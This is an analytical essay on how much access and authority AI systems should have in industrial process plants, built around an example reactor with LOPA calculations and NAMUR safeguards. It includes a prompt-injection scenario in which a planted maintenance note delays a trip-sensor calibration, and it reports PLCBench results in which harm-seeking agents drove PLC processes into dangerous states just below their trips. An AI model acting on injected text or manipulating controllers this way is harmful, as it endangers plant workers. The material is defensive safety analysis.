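People often describe read-only AI systems as safe, and read-only access is a reasonable place to start. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) plans a pilot at the physics laboratory CERN in which the assistant can query measurements, alarm histories and documents but cannot carry out control actions. The assistant would propose a few pre-approved commands only at a later stage, and an operator would have to confirm each one.

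An AI system with no permission to write and no path that accepts commands cannot directly move the reactor's feed valve, however badly it errs. The plant has to enforce both conditions. Many SCADA networks were designed for isolated sites and lack protections such as multi-factor authentication, according to *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026). On such a network, a path that engineers opened for reading might also carry a command. Equipment that physically allows data to flow only outwards prevents this.

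The claim fails when people or other software act on the output. GE Vernova's assistant cannot write to the control system, yet Fu and Gabriel warn that a wrong explanation of a shutdown can mislead the people responding to it. In their example, the assistant identified the conditions that could have caused a shutdown in October 2025, but archived measurements were needed to show which one had occurred. A valve had stayed near 97% open after the controller commanded it to close to 40%. On the reactor, an assistant might attribute a trip to a faulty sensor when the cause was a loss of cooling. An operator who believed this explanation could restart the feed into a hot vessel. Operators may also come to rely on such advice more than the plant intended.

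Software can remove even that chance for a person to notice. Suppose the AI system reads maintenance notes and drafts work orders, and a scheduling program accepts them automatically. An injected note could then postpone the calibration of the trip's temperature sensor, even though the AI system has no write access to the control network. The trip's probability of failure on demand would rise, but the LOPA would still list it as 0.01.

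Read-only access limits the damage an AI system can do. A system that can write to the process can also observe the effect and adjust its next command, so its errors and an attacker's instructions do more damage. But nobody would install a system whose output went unused, so a reviewer can expect every read-only system to influence some decision.

### The load on old controllers

Reading data can affect equipment even when nobody uses the AI system's output. A PLC's cycle time includes communication, as *A Secure Dual-MCU Architecture for Robust Communication of IIoT Devices* (2019) explains, so too many requests for data can delay the control program. *Analysis of Industrial Device Architectures for Real-Time Operations* (2020) describes tests in which floods of network traffic made a controller's output late or froze it at its last value. Those floods were deliberate attacks, and ordinary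 polling produces far less traffic.

*Interfacing the ControlLogix PLC over Ethernet/IP* reports measurements from 2001 that indicate the load on an old controller. Reading one value took 11 milliseconds on average, while reading about 15 together took 20. At those speeds, an AI system would need 2.2 seconds for each round of 200 values if it requested them one at a time, or about 0.3 seconds if it requested them in groups of 15.

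The load an AI agent puts on plant systems can also be hard to predict. In an early version of GE Vernova's assistant, the model chose what to look up, and it made anywhere from 0 to 31 database queries per question. The current version makes two. Those queries went to a separate database, but an agent that polled PLCs in the same way could overload an old one. The AI system can more safely read from the historian, which has already collected the data. In CISA's worked example of a maintenance project, data collection may not push the network above 80% of its bandwidth.

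### Questions for each data source

For everything the AI system reads, a reviewer can ask who can write to it, how recent it is, and what acts on the result. The answers for the example plant might be as follows.

| Data source | Who can write to it | How fresh it is | What acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historian temperatures | Sensors, the PLC and historian administrators | Up to ten minutes old | The planner, who compares batches |
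| Control logic | Control engineers | As of the last export | Engineers investigating a trip |
| Alarm messages | Engineers and anyone who can rename a device | A few seconds old | Operators |
| Maintenance notes | Technicians and contractors | Up to one shift old | A program that schedules work |
| Safety data sheets | Suppliers and anyone who handles the file | As of the revision date | The HAZOP team and the staff who load the vessel |

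The maintenance notes need attention first, because outside contractors can write them and a program acts on the system's output without review. The plant could have a supervisor approve any job that affects a protection layer. Historian data that are ten minutes old are good enough for comparing batches but not for advising an operator during a temperature rise. If the temperature is rising by 1 degree a minute, using only readings less than two minutes old would keep the error from delay within 2 degrees.

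Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) include similar questions in *ADMITBench*, a proposed test for industrial advice, but have not yet published results for any model. Advice fails the test if its evidence is unavailable, out of date or of unknown origin. They base trust in evidence on its source, regardless of how a model rates its trustworthiness. They also accept a recommendation to wait, check or call someone when the evidence is poor.

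David C recommends that while a model processes an outsider's text, it should have no more privileges than that outsider, a rule from an online discussion. At the example plant, the AI system would read and summarize a supplier's safety data sheet in a separate session, without access to the control logic, the HAZOP report or e-mail. Text hidden in the sheet could still corrupt the summary, so someone would need to check the hazards in it against a second source before the HAZOP team used them.

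## What the system can recommend or decide

A read-only AI system affects the reactor through the people and programs that act on its output, so a reviewer has to find out how much of each decision the plant leaves to a person. Engineers usually describe this with a scale of automation. The standard reference, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), builds on an older ten-step scale by Sheridan and Verplank, but five steps are enough for the example plant.

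| Step | What the AI system does on the reactor | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows a forecast that the vessel will pass 90°C | The feed stays the same |
| Recommend | Advises the operator to cut the feed by 20% | The feed stays the same |
| Act after approval | Prepares the new feed rate and sends it once the operator accepts | The feed stays the same |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces the new feed rate and sends it after two minutes | The feed changes |
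| Act alone | Sends the new feed rate and may report it afterwards | The feed changes |

The system at Port Arthur displays forecasts, Evonik's models recommend operating conditions, and the agents at Fadhili act alone. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes the difference between displaying and recommending as one between an attention signal, which alerts a doctor to a patient, and an action signal, which specifies the treatment.

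An AI system can have different authority at different stages of the same task. Parasuraman and his colleagues separate gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On the reactor, an AI system might decide alone which sensor readings to put on the screen, forecast the temperature from them, and then only recommend a feed rate. The operator would then judge that advice using readings the system had selected. A reviewer who looked only at the recommendation would class the system as advisory and miss its control over what the operator sees.

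### Hazardous decisions that move no equipment

Some of an AI system's decisions, such as how to rank alarms, can cause an accident even if the system sends no command to any valve. If it places a reactor's temperature alarm below 20 minor ones, the operator may reach it too late, even though the sensor and the alarm both worked. AI can also generate false alarms, which CISA warns can distract operators and lead to further human error.

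A permit to work is a written authorisation for a dangerous job, such as welding or entering a vessel. Suppose a technician has to clean the inside of the reactor, and an AI system approves the permit because the maintenance records list the nitrogen line as disconnected. If a contractor has since reconnected the line, nitrogen could displace the air in the reactor and suffocate the technician.

Postponing an inspection weakens a protection layer gradually. For a device that fails unnoticed between tests, engineers commonly estimate:

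average PFD = failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

If the plant tests the reactor's trip once a year, a PFD of 0.01 corresponds to 0.02 failures a year. Postponing the test by a year doubles the PFD to 0.02. The frequency of a burst vessel in the earlier LOPA then rises from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, twice the limit.

Such a postponement could look like sensible maintenance advice. Krans and Idzikowski give the example of an agent that notices that failures depend on how often equipment operates, and recommends scheduling maintenance by operating cycles instead of by date. That may suit a pump, but a trip valve rarely operates and can seize from lack of movement, so the same rule could leave it untested for years.

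Releasing a batch can move the hazard to equipment with fewer safeguards. If an AI system judges that a reaction has finished because the usual time has passed, it might release a batch that still contains unreacted ingredients. The reaction could then continue in a storage tank that has no cooling jacket or trip.

### What human approval needs

Plants often manage these risks by requiring a person to approve the AI system's proposals. Approval is a safeguard only if the approver would notice and reject a bad proposal, which requires time, independent information, competence and the authority to refuse.

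If an AI system proposes 100 setpoints a day and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take more than eight hours. An operator with other duties would probably shorten the checks or skip some.

The approver also needs information that does not come through the AI system. If the historian lags, an operator who checked the advice against it would see the same outdated temperature that the AI system used and would approve the advice. A reading from the trip's separate sensor would reveal the error.

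CISA warns that operators who depend on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skills to run equipment manually. Simulator sessions can help maintain those skills. Chemical Processing's *AI on the Plant Floor Is Not What You Think It Is* describes developers who connect an autonomous AI system to a simulator and have operators watch its decisions through a typical workday. The developers do this to validate the system, but a plant could use similar sessions to give operators practice in rejecting bad decisions.

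An operator's authority to refuse an AI system's advice depends on managers as well as written procedures. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports on research into workers who face penalties for overriding AI advice, even when they know better. The researchers call for clearer ways to raise concerns. An operator who expects to be blamed for every lost hour of production has a reason to accept a doubtful proposal to keep feeding the reactor.

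### A runaway that outpaces the check

Suppose the reactor's cooling fails completely while it is at 80°C, and the temperature begins to rise by 1 degree a minute. If the reaction doubles its speed every 10 degrees, as before, and enough unreacted ingredient remains in the vessel, the time to go from temperature T₁ to T₂ is:

time in minutes = 14.4 × (2^(−(T₁ − 80)/10) − 2^(−(T₂ − 80)/10))

| Temperature rise | Time taken |
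|---|---|
| 80 to 90°C | 7.2 minutes |
| 90 to 100°C | 3.6 minutes |
| 100 to 110°C | 1.8 minutes |
| 110 to 120°C | 0.9 minutes |

The alarm sounds at 90°C, and the trip should close the feed at 100°C. At the alarm, the AI system wrongly attributes the alarm to a faulty sensor and recommends continuing the feed. The operator needs five minutes to read the second sensor, check the cooling water and compare the feed with the recipe. When the operator finishes, the vessel is at 107°C, and 1.4 minutes have passed since the trip should have closed the feed.

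The analyst therefore gives no credit in this scenario for human approval or for the operator's ordinary response to the alarm. Even if the operator had more time, the analyst could not count the same person as two independent layers. If cooling fails once in ten years, the accident frequency is ten times the limit, as it was when the alarm shared the control loop's sensor.

An AI system that detected the cooling failure immediately would warn the operator 10.8 minutes before the trip. That is enough time for the five-minute check but less than the 20 minutes customarily allowed for responding to an alarm.

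The plant could instead let the AI system cut the feed without approval but require approval to increase or restart it, so that a delay in approval would leave the reactor in the safer state. Mistaken cuts would reduce production, and in some processes a sudden cut in feed is itself hazardous, so the HAZOP team would have to check each action separately.

### Experiments with control-room tasks

The most detailed evidence on AI advice in process control comes from an experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant, reported in *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025). The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. The researchers divided them into four groups with increasing levels of support and gave each person three faults to handle.

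In the two easier scenarios, participants had to maintain the pressure in a methanol tank after a fault in its nitrogen supply. In the hardest scenario, a failure in the cooling equipment set off a flood of alarms, and they had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a field operator could fix the fault.

The AI system detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and recommended a short procedure. It combined a probabilistic model of the plant with reinforcement learning, which supplied exact values for the controls. If an exact value fell outside the probabilistic model's range, participants saw only the range. The AI system had a lot of authority over analysis but none over execution, because participants made every change themselves.

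Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 participants, some with the AI system and some without, who all had procedures on screen. Those with the AI system switched the faulty control to manual faster, averaging 107 seconds instead of 276 in the first nitrogen scenario and 63 instead of 267 in the second. In the alarm flood they averaged 117 seconds instead of 190, but that difference was not statistically significant. Averaged over all three scenarios, plant recovery and the consequences of the faults were nearly the same in both groups.

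Participants with the AI system reacted faster but were less aware of the plant, scoring lower on questions about the situation asked during the task. Eye tracking also showed that they concentrated more on the AI's suggestions than on the procedures, their main independent means of checking the advice.

Amazu and colleagues used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. The first figure in each cell comes from a Bayesian network and the second from logistic regression.

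| Support | Second nitrogen scenario | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Unranked alarms, paper procedures | 69% / 79% | 22% / 31% |
| Ranked alarms, paper procedures | 87% / 84% | 52% / 38% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% / 87% | 36% / 43% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures and AI | 91% / 89% | 31% / 45% |

In the alarm flood, the AI group ranks third in one model and first in the other. With only 21 to 23 people analysed in each group, neither ranking is reliable. A direct comparison found no significant effect of the AI system on error rates in any scenario. Ranking the alarms did significantly reduce errors in the flood (p = 0.034), but this was one of about 30 tests in that comparison, so the result could be due to chance. If the effect is real, an AI system that ranks alarms badly could do considerable harm.

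Under either model, more than half of the participants with AI support would fail in the alarm flood, whereas analysts customarily assume in a LOPA that operators fail one time in ten. The comparison is unfair to working operators, because the participants had about an hour of training and the scenario was deliberately hard. But it shows how much the one-in-ten assumption depends on training and a manageable number of alarms.

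Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several participants in their experiment did not notice the AI's suggestion at first, and that participants frequently overlooked the button for acknowledging it. Many preferred the ordinary procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they were short of time and least able to check its advice. Participants stopped using the AI when its advice seemed to conflict with the procedures.

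Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested control values as optimal, so their experiment measured how people use good advice and provides little evidence of how often they would catch bad advice.

Other studies of plant operation are small or use students as well. Abbas and colleagues summarise a nuclear study in which 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time to decide with a support system. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a thorough test of AI advice on power-grid faults, with measures of trust, heart rate and violations of operating limits, but reports trying it on only one pilot participant. Larger studies with working operators seem feasible, since Chemical Processing describes an investigation of alarm management designed to use actual operators and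 a high-fidelity simulator.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

Research outside industry has studied wrong advice more directly. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid too much, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. On the reactor, an operator would make an error of commission by continuing the feed because the AI system blamed a sensor, and an error of omission by overlooking a cooling failure because the system did not forecast it.

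In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), over-reliance on a language-model assistant reached 56.4% among participants who trusted it highly. It fell to 42.4% when the assistant responded to high trust by giving reasons for a different answer. If an approver at the plant let through 56% of bad proposals, they would catch only 44 in 100, compared with 99 in 100 for the earlier hypothetical operator. Nobody has shown that the 56.4% figure applies to control rooms, where people have more training and more at stake.

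*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which the AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy did not change significantly, so seeing the answers did not make them better at finding the model's mistakes.

Explanations do not reliably correct how much people rely on AI advice. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding analysis written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the advice. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. Operators may still insist on explanations. Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at the chemical company Dow, said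 in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that operators and engineers abandon AI advisers that cannot explain their conclusions.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. A supervisor at the example plant could first record a decision on a permit or batch release, then compare it with the AI's recommendation. This takes extra time, so it would suit those decisions better than responding to a runaway reaction.

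### Whether approval protects the plant or moves the blame

The main reason to keep a person in the loop is that people can know things the AI system does not. A field operator may phone to report a leaking pipe, or the person at the screen may remember that a sensor failed in the same way last month. Krans and Idzikowski add that models that work well in normal operation can break down at physical extremes. They expect human oversight to continue in hazardous environments even after developers have validated autonomous agents.

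But people also perform worst at those extremes. They have little time to respond to a runaway and rarely get to practise for one. Most participants in the formaldehyde experiment failed in the alarm flood under either of the two estimates for the AI group. This is a good reason to leave the fastest actions to a simple automatic trip, but it does not justify removing people from slower decisions, such as permits and inspections, where they have time to find out more.

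Critics of nominal approval argue that it changes who gets blamed without making an accident less likely. An operator who has only 20 seconds and the AI's own data can do little except click "accept". After an accident, the operator's name is in the log, and the company can attribute the decision to human error. The overlooked acknowledgement button in the formaldehyde experiment supports part of this argument, because it shows that clicks can be a poor record of what people noticed or did.

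Defenders of approval can answer that this objection applies to badly designed approval. An operator with enough time, a separate sensor and the right to refuse can stop a bad proposal, and removing that person would leave nobody to do so. This answer is sound for plants that provide those conditions. Where they are missing, the critics are right, and approval should receive no credit in the LOPA, regardless of the written procedure.

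A plant can test which case applies by planting wrong proposals in simulator sessions and counting how many the operators approve. If operators catch all of 30 planted errors, the plant can be 95% confident that they would miss no more than about one in ten under those conditions, which matches the customary value of 0.1 for an alarm response. To support a value of 0.01, they would have to catch about 300 planted errors without a miss. The true miss rate could be higher, because operators who expect a test are likely to check more carefully than they would on an ordinary night shift.

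## What the system can change in the process

Some plants let an AI system send commands to equipment without anyone's approval. In those plants, the harm one bad command can do depends on which values the system's account can write.

### Seven write permissions on the reactor

The table ranks seven write permissions from least to most dangerous. As before, the normal setpoint is 80°C, the alarm sounds at 90°C and the trip closes the feed at 100°C.

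| Permission | Range | Speed | Reversibility | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report field | Text or numbers in a batch report | Hours or days, once someone acts on it | Easy until someone acts on it | The planner, perhaps |
| Bounded setpoint | 75 to 82°C | Minutes | Restore the old value | An operator watching the temperature trend |
| Unbounded setpoint | Any number the PLC accepts | Minutes | Restore the old value, though extra ingredient may remain in the vessel | An operator, or everyone once the alarm sounds |
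| Direct valve command | Fully closed to fully open | Seconds | Close the valve, though the ingredient already fed stays in | An operator watching the valve position, or everyone once the alarm sounds |
| Alarm limit | From 90°C to a temperature the vessel never reaches | Immediate, but with no effect until the next upset | Easy once someone finds it | Possibly nobody before the upset |
| Control logic | Everything the PLC drives or reports | The next control cycle, or months later | Reload an approved copy, perhaps after stopping the batch | An engineer who compares the program with that copy |
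| Trip setting | From 100°C to no trip at all | Immediate, but with no effect until the plant needs the trip | Easy once someone finds it, too late during a runaway | Possibly nobody before the yearly test |

A report field belongs in the first row only if no program acts on it. In the earlier example, the feed rate that the AI system wrote into a planning table reached the PLC within an hour, so permission to write to that table allowed the system to change the feed.

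A setpoint can be too low as well as too high. The control loop adjusts the feed until the reaction produces as much heat as the jacket removes. At 60°C the jacket removes two thirds as much heat as at 80°C, but the reaction runs at a quarter of the speed, so the vessel must hold more unreacted ingredient to produce that heat. If the reaction rate is proportional to the amount of unreacted ingredient, then at a setpoint of T:

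unreacted ingredient, relative to 80°C = (T − 20)/60 × 2^(−(T − 80)/10)

minutes from cooling failure to trip = 14.4 × 60/(T − 20) × (1 − 2^(−(100 − T)/10))

The second formula assumes, like the earlier runaway calculation, that the ingredient does not run out.

| Setpoint | Unreacted ingredient, relative to 80°C | Minutes from cooling failure to trip |
|---|---|---|
| 60°C | 2.7 | 20 |
| 75°C | 1.3 | 13 |
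| 80°C | 1.0 | 11 |
| 82°C | 0.9 | 10 |
| 98°C | 0.4 | 1.4 |

At 98°C the alarm sounds, but the vessel is still below the trip temperature, and a cooling failure would leave almost no time to respond. At 60°C the reactor looks safe and no alarm sounds, but the vessel already holds 2.7 times the usual amount of the ingredient, and the trip can only stop more from entering. The permitted range therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

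The order of the middle rows is debatable. A hazardous valve command starts an accident sequence, whereas a raised alarm limit removes a safeguard from a sequence that something else starts. In the earlier LOPA, the control loop fails 0.1 times a year. One hazardous valve command a year would raise the total of initiating events to 1.1 a year, making a burst vessel 11 times as frequent. Losing the alarm would make it 10 times as frequent, and losing the trip 100 times. The alarm limit ranks higher here because the change can stay hidden for months, but the order would reverse if the AI system sent many hazardous valve commands.

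Permission to change the control logic includes most of the permissions above it. An AI system that can rewrite the PLC's program, for example by running code on an engineering workstation, can move the valve and delete any limit the program places on setpoints. The trip setting ranks last because the trip is meant to catch errors in everything else.

### Clamps, rate limits, timeouts and fallback

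A plant can limit the effect of a command after it arrives. NAMUR, an association of process companies that use automation, has published a recommendation, NE 194, for connecting outside control software to a plant's own control system. The recommendation includes limits on values and on how fast they change, a watchdog that monitors whether the software is available, and rules for returning to ordinary control.

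A clamp keeps a value within a fixed range. If the upper limit is 82°C and the AI system sends a setpoint of 95°C, the PLC either rejects it or uses 82°C. The range has to be absolute, because if the PLC accepted any change of up to 2°C from the current setpoint, nine changes could take the reactor from 80 to 98°C. The clamp also has to be stored where the AI system has no write access.

A rate limit controls how quickly a value can change. At 1 degree every ten minutes, an AI system with no clamp would need three hours to raise the setpoint from 80 to 98°C. The delay helps only if someone notices the change in that time. A rate limit on the feed valve could also delay a necessary shutdown, so the plant might apply it only to commands that open the valve.

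A timeout ends the AI system's control when its messages stop. Suppose the system is positioning the feed valve directly and loses its connection just as the cooling fails. With a ten-minute timeout, the vessel would reach 97°C before ordinary control took over, compared with 81°C for a one-minute timeout. NE 194 also provides for freeze times, which can detect a reading that has stopped changing, such as the last value a historian keeps repeating after a sensor fails.

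Fallback is simplest when the AI system writes only setpoints, because the PLC's loop is still running and can continue with the last accepted value or a standard one. If the AI system has been moving the valve itself, the loop has to take over from the valve's current position without making it jump. NE 194 also covers partial operation, in which the outside software controls some variables and the plant's own system controls the rest.

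None of these measures guarantees a safe temperature. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes limits on commands, which software can guarantee, from limits on future sensor readings, which it can only predict will be met. On the reactor, a clamp can guarantee that the setpoint never exceeds 82°C. But if the loop's sensor reads 10 degrees low, the vessel will settle at 92°C at that setpoint, even though every command is within its limits.

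### Checking requests on the plant side

Clamps limit each value separately, but whether a change is safe may depend on what the plant is doing. Another NAMUR recommendation, NE 178, describes a scheme called verification of request, in which outside software has no write access to the controllers. Instead, it sends requests, which systems on the plant side accept or reject. Pakala and Diedrich describe the steps in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*. If an AI system asked to raise the reactor to 82°C, they would work as follows.

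| Step | What the plant side checks | On the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Who sent the request, and whether they may send it | The AI system has a valid certificate |
| Verification | Whether the request meets the plant owner's rules | 82°C is within the permitted range |
| Mapping | Which equipment values the request refers to | The temperature setpoint in the PLC |
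| Acceptance | Whether the plant and its staff are ready | A batch is running and an operator is present |
| Mapping verification | Whether every resulting change is needed and possible | The setpoint is below 82°C and cooling water is flowing |

If a request involves several changes, the plant carries out all of them or none. For example, if the AI system asked for more feed and more cooling together, making only the first change could start a runaway reaction. The plant also records each request and reply with the time. According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, the replies show the sender how far a request has progressed without revealing the plant's internal design.

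Pakala and Diedrich demonstrated the scheme on a water tank with one inlet valve and one outlet valve. The outside software could make only two requests, to open or to close the inlet. The plant side rejected a request to close it if the water was below the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum levels, because the tank might then run short. The same request could therefore succeed or fail depending on the water level, which a fixed clamp could not achieve.

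The tank shows that engineers can program these steps, but it was too simple to show how many bad requests the steps would stop in a refinery. The checks cover only conditions that someone thought to write down, and they can fail when the readings are false, as in Xia's solar experiment. On the reactor, the plant side should confirm the temperature with a sensor that neither the AI system nor the control loop uses.

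### Cooling systems and a chemical plant

Google and the Japanese chemical company ENEOS Materials both had people carry out AI recommendations before letting AI control equipment directly.

In 2016 Google tested a system that recommended cooling settings for its data centres, and reported that the system cut cooling energy by 40%. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators found carrying out the recommendations too much work, and asked whether the system could do so itself. By August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling in several data centres.

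Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards low-confidence actions and those that break the operators' safety rules. The data centre's local control system then checks the remaining actions against its own rules. If the AI system breaks a safety limit, control passes smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can return to the ordinary rules at any time.

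Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings for safety. The efficiency gain grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The 30% figure comes from comparing a year's performance with past performance, while the 40% came from tests of the earlier system, so the difference between them does not measure how much the narrower range reduced savings. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that savings reported for such systems are not always comparable and may be of little use for predicting what another site would achieve.

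Luo and colleagues, a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, later tested a similar method on the chillers of a university campus and a mixed-use building. Their system used reinforcement learning. It considered 100,000 possible actions at a time and predicted 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. Several neural networks made each prediction, and the system kept a safety margin that grew with their disagreement:

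predicted value + margin factor × standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

If such a system ran the reactor, it might predict a peak of 85°C with a standard deviation of 2°C. With a margin factor of 2, it would treat the peak as 89°C and reject the action if the limit were 88°C. The margin offers little protection when all the networks were trained on records without runaways, because they may all make the same wrong prediction.

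The system also retrained itself every day and sometimes chose actions partly to learn from them. A hazard review of such a system can't rely on tests of last month's model. The building's own control system could alter an action before it reached the equipment, and that check stayed in place when the model changed. Luo and colleagues could tolerate small violations of some limits because a slightly warm building is only uncomfortable, but even a small violation may be unacceptable in a reactor.

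The chemical plant let its AI system control the process more directly. Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes AI that directly sets controls, such as valve positions, from AI that enters setpoints for an existing loop and AI that only suggests setpoints to people. At Yokkaichi in Japan, Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning system positions two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The valves affect the column's liquid level and how much waste heat it uses. Operators used to adjust them about every 15 minutes because conventional control methods had not worked, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

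The companies trained the system in a simulator and checked its decisions against plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its proposals and entered by hand the ones they accepted. The system then ran the valves for 35 days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced the system's formal adoption after nearly a year of testing. The plant kept its alarms and its interlocks, which block unsafe actions, and ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

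| | Google data centres | Two commercial buildings | ENEOS distillation column |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI controls | Fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment | 12 chiller-plant settings, including on/off commands | Two valves |
| Limits | Operators' safety rules, a narrowed range and local checks | Fixed command limits, predicted limits and building-system checks | Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks |
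| Fallback | Ordinary rules | Trane's rule-based controller | Ordinary control system, with people adjusting the valves |
| Result | About 30% better cooling efficiency | 9% and 13% less energy | 40% less steam than manual control |
| Latest public status | In use in 2018 | Trials reported in 2022 | In routine use in 2026, after more than four years |

The list of Google's equipment comes from MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Google's more recent *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives the energy efficiency of its data centres in 2025 but does not mention AI control of cooling, so it does not show whether the 2018 system is still running. It is also uncertain whether that system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, although Luo and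 colleagues describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's.

The operators at Yokkaichi can stop the AI system, but some seem to have hesitated to do so during its 35-day test. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't expected. A similar call during a runaway could delay operators by minutes when they need to act immediately. Taking over from the AI also requires manual skills, which four years of automatic operation may have weakened.

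Yokogawa's accounts do not make clear how often the model has changed. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same model kept working after the plant was modified during a shutdown, but its later account describes a new version that started in April 2022 after a shutdown. These may be different shutdowns. A reviewer would need the dates to know which version the evidence covers.

Control Global, in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, reports no problems with the model in more than four years. This is good evidence that the system can do its job. However, at 95% confidence, four years without a failure is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.75 failures a year. Showing that the system fails no more than once in ten years, the usual figure for an ordinary control loop, would take about 30 years without a failure, or a shorter failure-free period across several similar columns. A LOPA should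 therefore not assume that the AI system is more reliable than the loop it replaces.

### Language models as controllers

Google's and Yokogawa's systems learned from numerical data. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested whether a general-purpose language model could control a physical process without such training. The model had to keep the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters at a target by setting the power of each between 0 and 0.3 watts. A fan blew on one heater to imitate a fault.

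One language-model agent proposed power settings for the heaters. Other agents checked whether each proposal would bring the temperature closer to the target and stay within the power range, and requested a new one if it failed either check. The researchers compared the results with PID control, the standard control-loop formula, which corrects for the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. They also ran a simulated copy of the heaters.

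| Controller | Average error, physical heaters | Average error, simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 degrees | 0.21 degrees |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 degrees | 0.62 degrees |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 0.82 degrees |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 1.29 degrees |
| Llama 3.2 | not tested | 1.88 degrees |
| Llama 3 8B | not tested | 2.12 degrees |

Vyas and Mercangöz call the performance similar to PID control. That is fair for the physical heaters, where GPT-3.5's average error was about a third larger than PID's, but in the simulation it was three times as large. The models sometimes made basic physics errors, such as ignoring heat losses or giving both heaters equal power when one was already hotter. One model predicted a rise of 3.7 degrees between the 3rd and 30th seconds, when the correct figure was 0.5. Current models are much more capable and would probably make fewer such mistakes.

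Delay is harder to fix with better reasoning, because a model that reasons for longer may also take longer to answer. On the physical heaters, the model took 34 seconds on average to make a decision, and up to 73. The heaters kept running on the previous command during that time, so the model's readings went out of date. In the simulation, the researchers avoided this problem by pausing the heaters while the model worked. In the example reactor, the temperature would rise by about 0.6 degrees during a 34-second delay at the start of the earlier runaway, but by about 2.5 degrees once the vessel reached 100°C.

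The experiment's safety checks were also weaker than a clamp in a PLC, because they relied on a language-model agent to call a checking tool and report the answer correctly. The general design hands control to a cautious fallback policy or a person when the agents cannot find an acceptable action, but in the heater experiment the system applied the best action available once it had used up its attempts. A plant using this arrangement would need a separate clamp to stop a bad final action.

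The researchers expect language models to be used at first to advise on tasks such as changing setpoints. They consider PID control better for loops that need fast responses. On the reactor, a language model could propose a setpoint between 75 and 82°C every few minutes while the PLC continued to control the valve.

### PLCBench and deliberate harm

In August 2026, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tested in *PLCBench* what AI agents trying to cause harm could do with access to industrial controllers. They gave agents from five model families network access to four commercial programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Each PLC controlled four simulated processes in turn, involving tanks and heaters. An agent succeeded if it brought a process into a specified harmful state and kept it there for 30 seconds.

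| Furthest point reached | Runs | Share of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before a valid read from the PLC | 98 | 40.8% |
| Read data but made no write that could affect the process | 5 | 2.1% |
| Made such a write but did not achieve the lasting effect | 62 | 25.8% |
| Achieved the lasting effect | 75 | 31.3% |

The overall success rate depends heavily on which models are tested. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192. A reviewer should therefore pay more attention to the strongest model's results than to the average.

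In 137 of the 142 runs in which an agent read data from a PLC, the agent went on to make a write that could affect the process. The researchers had deliberately left the PLCs writable, so this does not show how often PLCs in real plants are mistakenly left writable, but it does confirm that a connection opened for reading may also carry commands.

Some of the harmful states began just before the simulated plant's protection acted. In one tank, the harmful state began at 85% full and the protection started at 90%. Similarly, a setpoint of 98°C in the example reactor is dangerous but does not activate the trip. Zhou and colleagues recommend three defences, which they did not test: limiting which values a session can change, checking changes against the state of the process, and keeping independent safeguards off the interface that accepts the writes.

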